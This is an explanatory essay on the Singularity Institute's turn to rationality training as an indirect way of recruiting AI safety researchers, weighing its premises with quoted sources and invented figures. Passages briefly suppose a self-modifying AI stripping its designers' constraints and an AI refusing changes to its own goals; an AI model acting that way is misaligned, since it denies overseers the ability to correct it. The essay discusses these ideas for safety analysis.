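# Rationality training as an indirect strategy for producing AI safety researchers

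## The Singularity Institute's turn to teaching rationality

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity, founded in 2000, that aimed to make the arrival of very capable AI go well for humanity. From 2006 it put much of its effort into teaching people to reason better. Its leaders expected some of those people to come to understand the dangers of AI and work on them. This was an indirect strategy for producing AI safety researchers, people whose main work is reducing those dangers through technical, strategy or policy research. The direct route would have been to do the research, argue for it openly and recruit people who already had the technical skills. It is an open question whether the indirect strategy produced researchers the field would otherwise have lacked, and what the Institute gave up to pursue it.

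AI risk is the danger that AI systems more capable than people will cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The worry comes partly from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and that this process might accelerate into an "intelligence explosion". Nothing obvious would halt it at the human level. Neurons, for example, fire a couple of hundred times a second at best, which is slow by the standards of electronics. Even without malice, such a system might destroy something people care about if its goals left that thing out, and by then nobody might be able to stop it.

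The Institute called its remedy Friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose designers have given it goals that are good for humanity. Someone has to work out which goals to give the system, and those goals then have to survive while the system rewrites its own program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and main researcher, used an example to show why they might survive. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI should refuse changes to its own goals. But the argument is informal, and in 2011 Yudkowsky admitted that he could not make it formal. The standard mathematics of rational choice breaks down when an agent reasons about altering the part of itself that does the altering. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, adds to the difficulty because it implies that no consistent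 proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own soundness. Such work requires rare mathematical ability, and the Institute had very few people.

### The Institute before 2006

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about the "Singularity", by which the Institute later meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution for reaching it. He founded one in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs. Its stated purpose in tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". He came to see in those first years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began.

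Yudkowsky (2001) announced to a mailing list, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, that the Institute could take tax-deductible donations from April 2001, but few came. The Atkinses funded his research fellowship, which paid $24,000 a year and included rent-free housing on their property. Their money ran out in November 2002, and Yudkowsky (2002) asked the list for help in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. An earlier donor had covered another four months. After that, he would live on his savings and then look for a job. He said he would count that outcome as failure because he did not believe that anyone could do the work part-time.

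Eighteen months later, little had improved. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first newsletter, sought donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The full list of donors for March and April 2004 consisted of one gift of $7,000, one of $1,200, two of $200, and five people who together gave $280 a month. The Institute hoped to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI with the breadth of human thought. Its development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. Tyler Emerson had just become executive director, and there was also an advocacy director and a handful of volunteers. Brandon Reinhart, who went through the tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), found that the Institute had about $32,450 at the end of 2004.

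Emerson called the search for developers a top priority and recruited directly, asking software engineers and cognitive scientists who already believed in the project to write in. But Yudkowsky had already thought of another way to find them. Timelines records that in April 2003 he told the mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. He began blogging on the subject more than three years later. Rice supposes that the book became the Sequences, the essays Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 to 2009. This is reasonable, though the essays reached a far wider audience than programmers.

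### What rationality meant

On his personal website, Yudkowsky describes writing about human rationality and writing about AI as separate roles. His writing on rationality drew on probability theory, decision theory (the mathematics of choosing between actions) and experimental psychology.

LessWrong, the community blog that he later founded, distinguishes epistemic rationality, which is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which is choosing actions that achieve one's goals. According to the site's summaries of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, both are connected with probability theory and decision theory, but these formal theories do not cover everything that makes rationality hard for people. Neither kind of rationality requires a cold temperament, since someone who rationally believes that something good has happened can rationally be happy about it.

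A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that people make predictably and in the same direction. In scope insensitivity, for example, the amount people are willing to pay to relieve a harm rises very little with the number of victims, and may be barely higher for a problem a thousand times larger.

Bayesian updating is the standard method for changing a belief by the right amount when new evidence arrives. The *R:A-Z Glossary*, a companion to the book edition of the Sequences, gives the rule, Bayes's theorem, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

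P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence equals the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose a mechanic knows that one in ten cars coming in has a failing battery, and that headlights flicker in 80% of those cars and 20% of the others. Of every 1,000 cars, 80 of the 100 with a failing battery and 180 of the 900 with a sound one will have flickering headlights. If a car's headlights flicker, the mechanic should therefore raise the probability of a failing battery from 10% to 80/260, or about 31%. Many people would guess nearly 80%, because they attend to the vivid symptom and forget how rare the fault is, which is also a well-known bias. A second, independent symptom of the same strength would raise the probability to 64%. Each piece of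 evidence should change a belief by an amount that one can calculate.

### From a blog to a training organisation

Yudkowsky's posts on rationality grew over ten years into workshops and a separate charity. The organisations then turned back towards AI.

- November 2006: the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog on which Yudkowsky wrote for a public that already included some AI researchers (Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued with him there in 2008).
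- 2006 to April 2009: Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, essays on reasoning, science and AI, for the readers of Overcoming Bias and then of LessWrong.
- February 2009: he opened LessWrong, which by August 2011 had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than two dozen places, by the count in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011).
- February 2010: he published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a serial novel that ran until March 2015 and carried his ideas to readers of fan fiction, including four people who were among the Institute's larger donors in 2013.
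- 2011: the Institute ran a Rationality Minicamp and a Rationality Boot Camp, to teach in person those who could spare the time, which for the Boot Camp meant early June to mid-August.
- 2012: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over the training as a separate charity, and by early 2020 it had held about 60 workshops for people who wanted to improve their own reasoning.
- January 2013: the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in April its director announced less public outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI, work for a much smaller audience.
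- December 2016: CFAR announced that it would concentrate on the thinking skills of people working to reduce AI risk.

By 2011 rationality work took up a large part of the Institute's budget, which was still small. In February, staff told Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed them for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the Institute spent around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky was its best-paid employee, at about $80,000, and staff said his main task was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. They also said, under the heading "evangelism", that they were getting more people interested to prepare for a later Friendly AI team.

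The leaders meant the arrangement to be temporary. In August 2011 the Singularity Institute's list of opportunities included handing rationality training to another organisation so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky was to finish his books and return to that research. The planners still expected the books to reach "new audiences that may contain the technical researchers we need".

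### Why the Institute changed course

Yudkowsky explained the change more than once, and his explanations do not quite match. The 2003 message had a narrow aim, to draw in a few exceptional programmers. By the time he was blogging daily, readers were guessing. In September 2008 he published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, about his late discovery that he did not yet know how to build a Friendly AI. One reader quoted a message of December 2002 in which Yudkowsky had said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and concluded that "this blog is his human enhancement project!" Another replied that he had suggested something similar six weeks before and that Yudkowsky had denied it. (The denial is second-hand, and it may have been a denial of that particular description only.)

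In the March 2009 essay *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called it a "not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong that many causes benefit from the spread of rationality. The Singularity Institute was an extreme case, he wrote, because "after years of bogging down" he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". He was using a programming term to mean that he had put off the original job to work on one it depended on. He wanted to reach supporters and sympathetic bystanders as much as researchers, and he accepted that many of the people he taught would go off to other causes. The Institute was blunter in its list of achievements for 2009. It called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows, who came to work with it for a few months, had first heard of the Institute there.

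In 2011 Yudkowsky gave a third version. He said that after a few years of failing to get other people involved, he had realised he must go back and explain the basics that people needed before they could follow the advanced arguments. An audience that had never heard of scope insensitivity, or of comparing causes by how much good an extra dollar would do, would in his view always prefer a charity with more immediate appeal. In this version the essays were a prerequisite course for the case about AI, rather than a lure for programmers or a public service that many causes might share. A comment from the same year, in the LessWrong discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, attributes the blogging and the book "in part" to recruitment, which is perhaps the safest description.

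Around 2013, a member of the Institute's staff wrote that its writing about high technology had not attracted enough people who could think sanely about the future, so Yudkowsky built a community devoted to good thinking. In this account, the Institute went back to pressing the case about AI once he had gathered enough such people. That sounds like a two-stage plan, but the writer joined after the change, and statements from the time are less orderly. They support the account of the Institute's frustration, and the 2003 message shows that the hope of recruiting through a book on rationality was not invented later. However, there is no evidence in these statements that anyone in 2006 had decided when the Institute would return to AI or how many researchers it should have by then.

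Yudkowsky also said in 2011 that the Institute had been growing faster, and attracting more interesting people, since he sat down to explain the basics. Donations are weak evidence for this. Reinhart found that they rose steadily from 2006, but traced the rise to new large donors, three of whom together gave $323,000 in 2007. One of the three, the investor Peter Thiel, had already matched $100,000 of other donors' gifts in a fundraiser that closed in February 2006, nine months before Overcoming Bias began. So at least part of the Institute's recovery came before the essays and had some other cause.

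## The argument for the strategy, premise by premise

Yudkowsky came closest to stating the strategy as a plan in February 2009, just before LessWrong opened. He wrote that one of his simpler motives for blogging was to "produce rationalists" first and then try to recruit some of them. He used "rationalists" to mean people who can "shut up and multiply", his phrase for working out how much good an action would do and acting on the answer even when it feels wrong. Years of trying to launch a movement around the Singularity directly had made no progress.

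This gives a motive and an order of work. To conclude from it that a charity worried about AI should put its effort into teaching people to reason, one needs five premises:

1. AI risk is hard to understand without unusually good reasoning.
2. People can learn to reason that well if someone teaches them.
3. Enough of those who learn will choose to work on AI risk.
4. Enough of those who choose it will be able to do the research.
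5. The Institute gets more researchers this way than it would by putting the same effort into the direct route.

The list is a reconstruction from essays, comments and planning documents. Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued at length that working on AI risk requires good reasoning and that people can learn to reason well. They wrote much less about how many of the people they taught would choose to work on AI risk or be good at the research, and very little about what the direct route would have produced for the same effort.

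### What the Institute argued and what it assumed

The claim that it takes unusual reasoning to recognize AI risk has the clearest support. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (reprinted on the website Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky wrote that it takes "a little more rationality than usual" to see the case for many causes, and he gave the Institute as an extreme example. He made the same point in 2011 when he remarked on audiences who have never heard of scope insensitivity. But there are several reasons people might not work on AI risk. They may not follow the argument that a very capable AI would be dangerous, they may follow it and think it false, or they may accept it and still care more about an immediate concern. Scope insensitivity mainly explains the last of these, since someone who gives to a charity for sick kittens instead may have understood the argument about AI.

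Yudkowsky was optimistic that rationality could be taught. *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (Yudkowsky 2009) lists things that a religious scientist evidently was not applying, including what counts as evidence and why, how to tell a real answer from a phrase that merely stops curiosity, and how to give up an old belief. He thought these rather basic, and suggested that one undergraduate course with no prerequisites might be enough for a quick introduction to nearly all of them. His colleagues knew that outsiders might doubt whether there was anything to teach. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, wanted to assemble a panel of recognised experts to sort out the academic literature on confusing practical subjects such as nutrition. The panel would give people better advice and also demonstrate that "skill at making sense of the world" exists.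 Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* rejects as untrue a much larger promise that it finds implicit in the Sequences: that an art of better thinking exists, that its teachers have worked it out, and that whoever learns it can join a small elite shaping the future of humanity.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that many of the people he taught would choose other work. In February 2009 he wrote that one had to be willing not to recruit all the rationalists one created. He gave no figure for how many the Institute needed to keep. The strategy also assumes that the case for AI risk is sound, which he had no reason to spell out because he was confident of it. If the case were mistaken, a good course in reasoning would lead its best students away from it. Even a sound case might not be enough, since instrumental rationality is skill at achieving the goals one already has. A student who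 agrees that AI is the greatest danger of the century may still want to be a composer.

As for ability, in the same February 2009 post Yudkowsky listed the steps to a Friendly AI, working backwards from the day someone switches it on. Before that, people must write and teach the program, before that they must work out the theory, and before that the Institute must recruit theorists. For this it would need regular funding and "mathematically smart people" who had grasped "cognitive naturalism" at gut level. Cognitive naturalism is roughly the view that thinking is part of the natural world and needs no special ingredient. In this list the mathematical talent comes from somewhere else and the essays add a way of looking at minds, so the strategy had to reach people who were already able.

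*Raising the Sanity Waterline* supports the same conclusion, though Yudkowsky was making a different argument. His examples of eminent people who had missed the basics were two Nobel laureates, the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, both religious. If Aumann could do prize-winning mathematical work without the course Yudkowsky imagined, then research ability and general rationality are separable, and teaching rationality will not reliably produce researchers. One might reply that Friendly AI is unlike game theory because its difficulty lies in judgement. Yudkowsky believed something like this. In 2011 he expected nearly all the difficulty to be in finding out which theorem was true and worth proving, rather than in proving it. But he also said that he would probably need to study mathematics for at least a year before he could go on.

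The remaining step is the comparison with the direct route, which rests mostly on the Institute's disappointing early years. Yudkowsky described what had failed as an attempt to build an organisation directly around the Singularity. The failure is evidence about that attempt, which a handful of people made with very little money, but it is weaker evidence about other direct methods, such as spending years writing technical papers for AI researchers. When someone later asked him whether the Institute could succeed without CFAR, he answered that he knew of no good way to increase its funding or its number of core researchers without rationalists, and that the people who thought it should be possible had not tried. This is a fair reply to a critic, but it does not compare the two routes. Around 2013, a colleague granted that the Institute's writing about AI had brought in several useful people,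 though he thought too few.

Some of the premises could be true while others are false. Even if AI risk is hard, the teaching was good, and the students were willing and able, the direct route might have produced more researchers. The strategy could also have worked even if the teaching had no effect on how people reasoned. The essays might have attracted clever people who already enjoyed reading about evidence and probability, and the Institute could have recruited from that audience.

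Early LessWrong readers noticed that it was hard to tell whether the essays trained people to reason better or attracted people who were already inclined to. When one commenter on *Raising the Sanity Waterline* reported that the blog Overcoming Bias had changed how several people thought, another replied that the sample was unrepresentative, since nobody would start reading such a blog without already wanting to be a rationalist. The first agreed and suggested teaching the material to a small college seminar, then following up a year later. The distinction mattered a good deal to the Institute. If the essays worked by selecting people, it would not need to test whether readers' reasoning had improved, and it could get better results by showing the essays to more mathematicians.

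### A saner society or a few researchers

The "sanity waterline" is Yudkowsky's image for the general level of reasoning in a population. As it rises, common errors sink out of sight. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline* he used religion as an example of such an error and compared it to a dead canary in a coal mine, a sign of a wider problem. In his view, getting rid of religion alone would bring some improvement but leave the poor reasoning behind it in place.

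Yudkowsky then proposed a thought experiment. A teacher gives a course on general methods of reasoning without mentioning religion, dropping obvious hints about it or using it in examples. Five years later, researchers survey the students and compare how many have lost their religion with the number in a control group. The slightest move against religion in the classroom invalidates the result. He asked what the teacher should teach and offered a list from his own essays, including the rules of probability, the pressure to conform, and how to notice when one has fixed a conclusion in advance.

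The experiment does not involve AI, but with AI risk in place of religion it would be a strict version of the indirect strategy, in which teachers teach the general skill, don't mention the particular conclusion, and later count how many people reached it. It would have been a good test, though some of the comments suggest how it might have failed. One reader, who taught people to change their own habits of thought, said that most people are astonishingly bad at going from the general to the specific, and that few students would apply the lessons to religion unless somebody brought it up. In this reader's experience, the beliefs that most need examining do not feel like beliefs to the person who has them. Another commenter suspected that people had the tools but lacked an incentive to use them. A third pointed to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists assign patients homework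 that involves applying a method to their own beliefs as these come up. If the first reader was right, most students who hear nothing about AI will not reach the conclusion by themselves.

The ambition in this post is for a whole society, including "the highest halls of science", whereas in 2003 Yudkowsky had been looking for a few exceptional programmers. He and his colleagues treated these two aims as one for years. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, later recalled that when Yudkowsky first announced that the Institute wanted a separate rationality organisation, they thought of reaching hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, through clubs and schools, with funding from the kind of donor who gives to art museums. By the first workshops in 2012, she said, they had mostly moved to teaching people who were easy to teach because they would pay, practise and care.

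Improving a society's reasoning and finding Friendly AI researchers require different audiences. To improve a society's reasoning, teachers have to reach people with no interest in the subject, probably as children. One commenter thought they would need to start with songs in kindergarten for the lessons to become second nature. Finding researchers requires the attention of perhaps a few hundred mathematically gifted people, most of them young enough to change their plans, and any effect on other readers is incidental.

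Mass teaching and a search for researchers also call for different methods. Mass teaching has to be short and simple enough for an ordinary teacher to repeat, and it need never mention AI. A search can use long, demanding material that most readers abandon, because finishing it helps identify suitable people. The Sequences are far too long for schools, but their length makes them useful for this kind of filtering. Whoever runs the search must eventually mention AI and offer readers something to do about it.

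Success would also look different. When LessWrong reran *Raising the Sanity Waterline* in March 2013, readers argued about how to measure the waterline. One was depressed by how little progress there seemed to have been in four years. Another asked for evidence of any change at all, and suggested tracking how often the press mentions specific follies, such as horoscopes and homeopathy, and how much people spend on them. The same commenter noted that people who could no longer buy homeopathy would buy healing crystals instead, so someone would have to keep updating the list. A third reader cited signs of improvement, including the decriminalisation of marijuana and a libertarian trend among the young, and a fourth countered with the economic policies of Europe's leaders and the growing power of political Islam. These examples seem to reflect the commenters' politics at least as much as anybody's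 reasoning.

New researchers are easier to count than improvements in public reasoning. If one gifted mathematician joins the field who would otherwise have stayed out, the search for researchers has achieved something, even if the average reader reasons no better. A small fall in belief in astrology across a whole country would be a major success for public reasoning, but it might not bring the Institute any researchers.

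A more reasonable society might still deal better with AI, since its officials, donors and engineers would find the danger easier to understand. Some supporters of CFAR have defended its work on these grounds. But this is a separate argument that doesn't depend on anyone changing career, and evidence for it doesn't show that the Institute was producing researchers. LessWrong's 100,000 monthly visitors in 2011 were far too few to make a whole society more reasonable, though they might have been plenty for finding potential researchers, depending on who they were.

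### Sharing the cost of rationalists

Yudkowsky uses the argument of his common-interest essay to explain why the Institute should teach people even if most of them end up elsewhere. Atheists, campaigners for legal marijuana and people worried about AI all find it hard to persuade an audience that reasons badly, so each group could point its supporters to the same standard material and spread a little rationality on the side. An atheist who teaches people to face an uncomfortable truth makes some of them better at listening to arguments about drug policy, and drug reformers can help atheists in the same way. Each cause gets only part of the benefit of its own teaching but also gains from the teaching of the others.

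The arrangement works only if each cause's supporters can stop talking about it for a while, "even though it is the best cause ever". Yudkowsky wanted people to keep arguments about which cause mattered most in specialised venues. He also argued on practical grounds that claiming to be the best adds little motivation and invites comparison with every other good cause. An unnamed organisation had done badly by telling people that supporting it was the best thing they could do, while the X Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology, had done very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do.

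One reader objected to this rule in the comments on *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, remarking sarcastically that opponents of religion should likewise keep quiet for the benefit of believers who accept evolution. Another replied that the rule applied only to the common area, just as a forum on some other subject might ban religion and politics because arguments about them tend to get heated.

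LessWrong's *topic that must not be named* records that Yudkowsky barred discussion of his own cause, the singularity and artificial general intelligence, until the end of April 2009, and that members joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named". He had explained in February that "Anything done with an ulterior motive has to be done with a pure heart." A writer who hopes to recruit through essays on rationality will write bad ones if he keeps bringing up the cause. Yudkowsky also feared that Friendly AI made people less enthusiastic about the humbler jobs on the way to it. Supporters of rationality could stay involved by handing out leaflets, holding events or writing to newspapers, but outsiders could do very little to help with a research problem in decision theory, and a leaflet seemed trivial compared with building the AI.

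Cause neutrality means teaching people to reason without steering them towards any particular cause. It probably helped LessWrong gain a wide audience, but it weakens the premise that enough of those taught will choose to work on AI risk, because readers hear less about it.

Sharing also creates a free-rider problem, in which people enjoy a common benefit and leave others to pay for it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* discusses this alongside other collective action problems.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs 10 units to turn one reader into a rationalist, and that each of five causes gains 4 units from the result. The total gain is 20, so the teaching is worth doing, but a cause that pays for it alone loses 6. If all five share the cost equally, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. If one pays nothing and the other four split the cost, it comes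 out 4 ahead and they each come out only 1.5 ahead, so each cause has an incentive to let the others pay.

Yudkowsky saw a possible "commons problem" but thought it would not be hard to deal with. If a group refused to share the rationalists it created, or to mention other projects to them, the common resources could stop mentioning that group. This penalty would work against such a group, but the essay has no remedy for the ordinary free rider, a group that teaches nobody, so has no rationalists to hoard, and still benefits when voters become more reasonable.

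*The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons*, a LessWrong post from about 2010, describes a similar problem among individuals. True beliefs contribute to prosperity that everyone shares, while a comforting or popular falsehood benefits the person who holds it. So people have little selfish reason to learn to reason better about public questions, and a cause that wants them to learn may have to pay for their training.

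Free-riding does not necessarily defeat the strategy, however. If the AI cause instead gained 12 units from each rationalist, its supporters should put in all 10 units themselves, even though other causes would benefit without contributing. Yudkowsky had some grounds for thinking that AI risk was in this position. If AI risk is harder to appreciate than other causes, better reasoning should help it more. Readers were also learning from someone whose main concern was AI, and they would eventually find that out despite the ban.

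The weak point is his assumption about competition. He asked causes not to see one another as rivals for a limited supply of rationalists, but his argument for this was about donors. He wrote that people keep their money in separate mental accounts and spread their gifts to reduce their regret if one cause fails, so hearing of another cause may increase the total they give. That may well be true of money, but a person who can support three charities in the same month can hardly have three full-time research careers. If a gifted reader goes into global health, AI safety loses that reader, at least for some years. The common-interest argument therefore works well for donors and sympathetic bystanders, but much less well for researchers, whom the Institute needed most.

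### The strategic plan of August 2011

Two and a half years later, the Singularity Institute turned these ideas into a strategic plan. Its leaders made the general case for rationality in one line, saying they needed "a larger community of critical thinkers" for recruiting, carrying out projects and raising money. They called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent". Yet in the same document they planned to hand rationality training to a new organisation.

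These positions are compatible, because an organisation can benefit from a community that somebody else trains. If the new organisation could raise its own money, the Institute would gain rationalists without having to pay for their training. However, the Institute would have less say over whom the new organisation taught and what it told them about AI.

The plan's section on finding researchers is more surprising, because it does not mention LessWrong. The Institute would visit universities, get to know professors who taught relevant subjects, and look for candidates at the Math Olympiad, Top Coder (a programming competition) and similar events that select for mathematical and programming ability. This is the direct route, or close to it, except that contest winners have the talent and have usually not yet chosen a field. LessWrong appears under the heading of mobilising people and resources,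 where its stated use is to "recruit supporters". The planners did not keep strictly to this division. They hoped to repeat the earlier progress that LessWrong's members had made together on decision theory, and they still thought that Yudkowsky's books might reach technical researchers.

Some of the order depended on donations. If they stayed level, the Institute would invite four to eight more research associates. If they rose by $500,000, it would hire two full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for talented young people. Participants would have qualified for the American training programmes for the mathematics and computing olympiads, or have comparable achievements, such as a top-50 finish in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They would learn some decision theory and try doing research. The planners hoped this might "even discover motivated talent" for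 the research team.

The programme reverses the order of the indirect strategy by starting with people who have already proved their ability in a contest and then finding out whether they care. The essays had started with people who cared about reasoning and left their ability to chance. By 2011, then, the Institute's leaders were hedging against the possibility that their readers could not do the research, though they did not say so. The plan includes no estimate of how many researchers either approach would bring in.

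### The two routes in invented numbers

The rough calculation below shows what such an estimate would have to include. All the figures are invented, and each percentage applies to the people remaining after the previous row.

| | Indirect route | Direct route, for equal effort |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 readers | 500 specialists |
| Take AI risk seriously | 10%, or 1,000 | 2%, or 10 |
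| Change career | 10%, or 100 | 50%, or 5 |
| Are able to do the research | 20%, or 20 | 80%, or 4 |

The indirect route produces 20 researchers and the direct route produces 4. Specialists are much more likely to have the ability needed, and those who are persuaded have a smaller career change to make, but hardly any are persuaded. If p is the share of specialists who come to take AI risk seriously, the direct route produces 500 × p × 0.5 × 0.8 = 200p researchers. The two routes produce the same number when p is 10%.

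Other changes would also close the gap. If only 4% of the readers who change career turn out to be able, the indirect route also yields 4. Some of the 20 might have found the field anyway, and the strategy deserves credit only for researchers who would otherwise have entered much later or never. If half would have come regardless, the indirect route has added 10, and persuading 5% of specialists would be enough for the direct route to match it, assuming none of those specialists would have come anyway.

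The answer depends heavily on the date because p does. In 2006 an established computer scientist who took up Friendly AI would have been joining a tiny charity, in a subject with almost no academic posts and no agreed problems, so even 2% might be generous. It also mattered that the Institute had little technical work to show such a person. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of the Institute's staff said that technical research got much more traction with academics than research on strategy did. As published problems, paid jobs and visibly capable AI systems appeared, specialists had more reason to listen and less to lose by moving. If p rises to 15%, the direct route yields 30 researchers for the effort that once yielded 4.

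Readers of general essays would become easier to persuade over the same period, so the indirect route's first percentage should rise too. But more of them would be hearing about AI risk from newspapers, colleagues and university courses, so fewer would be recruits the field would not have gained otherwise. The strategy's advantage therefore shrinks as an obscure subject becomes respectable. The strategy is also slow, since a student who finds the essays at seventeen may need ten years to become a useful researcher, and by then the specialists may be willing to listen.

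The comparison is even harder because the routes affect each other. If readers of the essays wrote some of the early papers that persuaded specialists, part of the direct route's later success is due to the indirect one. But if the Institute had spent those years on technical papers instead, p might have started rising sooner.

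## Does AI risk take unusual reasoning to understand?

The indirect strategy depends on AI risk being hard to understand without unusually good reasoning. If an ordinary intelligent person can see the danger after one clear explanation, or after watching AI systems improve for a few years, there was much less reason to teach people probability first.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) collects the psychological evidence that people judge such risks badly. Yudkowsky finished the draft shortly before Overcoming Bias began, and it appeared in 2008 as a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter covers catastrophes in general, and Yudkowsky wrote a separate one on AI for the same book.

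### How people misjudge catastrophes

In the chapter's best-known experiment, researchers told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and that nets over the ponds would save them. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average, the groups said they would accept tax increases of $80, $78 and $88 to pay for the nets, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the offer by a tenth. The usual explanation of this scope neglect is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their offer on how the picture makes them feel. People are only a little more sensitive to the number of human lives at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the stated death rate raised what people would pay from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times as much.

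Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People in one study thought accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. Residents of flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate the chance of one.

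The conjunction fallacy is rating a detailed story as more probable than one part of it. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second estimate was significantly higher, although two events together cannot be more likely than one alone. People also tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%. Yudkowsky applied this underestimation to extinction, which could happen in many ways, each of which may look negligible by itself.

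Yudkowsky also described overconfidence. In one set of experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the right number. Of 1,000 ranges, 426 missed it, when about 20 should have. An expert who calls a disaster a million-to-one chance without good data therefore deserves little trust. Yudkowsky included himself in the warning. He had once said there was a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and by 2006 he thought this "complete gibberish".

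All these experiments concern ordinary subjects such as birds, floods and diplomacy. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no one had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its future. Nearly everyone also makes these errors, which should distort people's judgement of nuclear war and pandemics as much as of AI. Yet plenty of people worry about nuclear war without having studied probability. The experiments are good evidence that people misjudge catastrophes, but much weaker evidence that AI is a special case.

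The nearest thing in the chapter to evidence about AI is Yudkowsky's account of his own mistake. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. Psychologists have found that people with little information merge risk and benefit into a single good or bad feeling, and he thought he had done the same. He later concluded that more powerful technologies had more difficult risks. He argued that skilled AI researchers would not automatically know how to think about such dangers, and he wanted "a curriculum for people like ourselves".

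### Three mistakes about AI

The Sequences became something like that curriculum. In the book edition, the essays run from belief and evidence through self-deception, evolution, physics and ethics to advice for groups who want to practise rationality. Several deal with particular mistakes people make about AI, but much of the collection looks remote from it. The contents page of the online version, *Rationality: A-Z*, describes a long run of essays on quantum mechanics as a "proving ground" for earlier lessons about evidence and simplicity. The same page also says that Yudkowsky's work in AI strongly informed his general approach to philosophy and the science of rationality.

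One common mistake is to imagine an AI as a person. When told that designers will give an AI good goals, some people answer that an AI able to rewrite its own program will "just remove any constraints". In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky lists this among the three most common first reactions to Friendly AI. These people are picturing somebody under orders who has wishes of their own and will escape at the first chance. Yudkowsky explains in *Humans in Funny Suits* why this comes so naturally. The only complicated minds our ancestors had to predict were human, and people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place.

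He argues against assuming that an AI will rebel by asking where its decision to remove the constraints would come from. It has to come from the program, because there is nobody else inside reading the instructions and deciding whether to obey. The Gandhi example makes the same point about goals. But this also means that readers cannot take comfort in the idea that somebody inside will supply whatever the designers forgot. A programmer cannot make a chess program by typing an instruction to play the best moves. Someone has to build the part that finds good moves, and the same is true of an AI that is supposed to do good.

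Only part of this correction still holds. An AI's behaviour still has causes in its program and training, but engineers now train large neural networks instead of writing out their decision rules, so they may not know what tendencies they have produced. The reader who feared that an AI would not do as its makers intended had a reasonable worry, even though the argument for it was poor.

Another mistake is to assume that intelligence brings human values with it. Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. The correct sizes are the prime numbers. The species can't define a correct heap, but they agree that 23 and 29 are correct and that 91, which is 7 × 13, is wrong. When they are about to build AI, a few sceptics warn that it might prefer heaps of 8. Most of the species find this absurd. Their cleverest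 people make the best heaps and their nearest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3, so they are sure that a vast intelligence will see immediately that 8 is wrong.

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* is meant to show that an AI could know all about prime numbers and have no wish to pile up pebbles. One commenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that an AI would easily work out that the species was talking about primes, so if its makers had programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make a heap of 8. The commenter concluded that people who build an AI that can communicate with them will give it a similar morality "without even trying". A reply pointed out that the commenter could also tell that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether they would now give up worrying about humans and spend a lifetime making prime-numbered heaps. The commenter's argument assumes that the makers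 have already given the AI the right goal, which is the difficult part.

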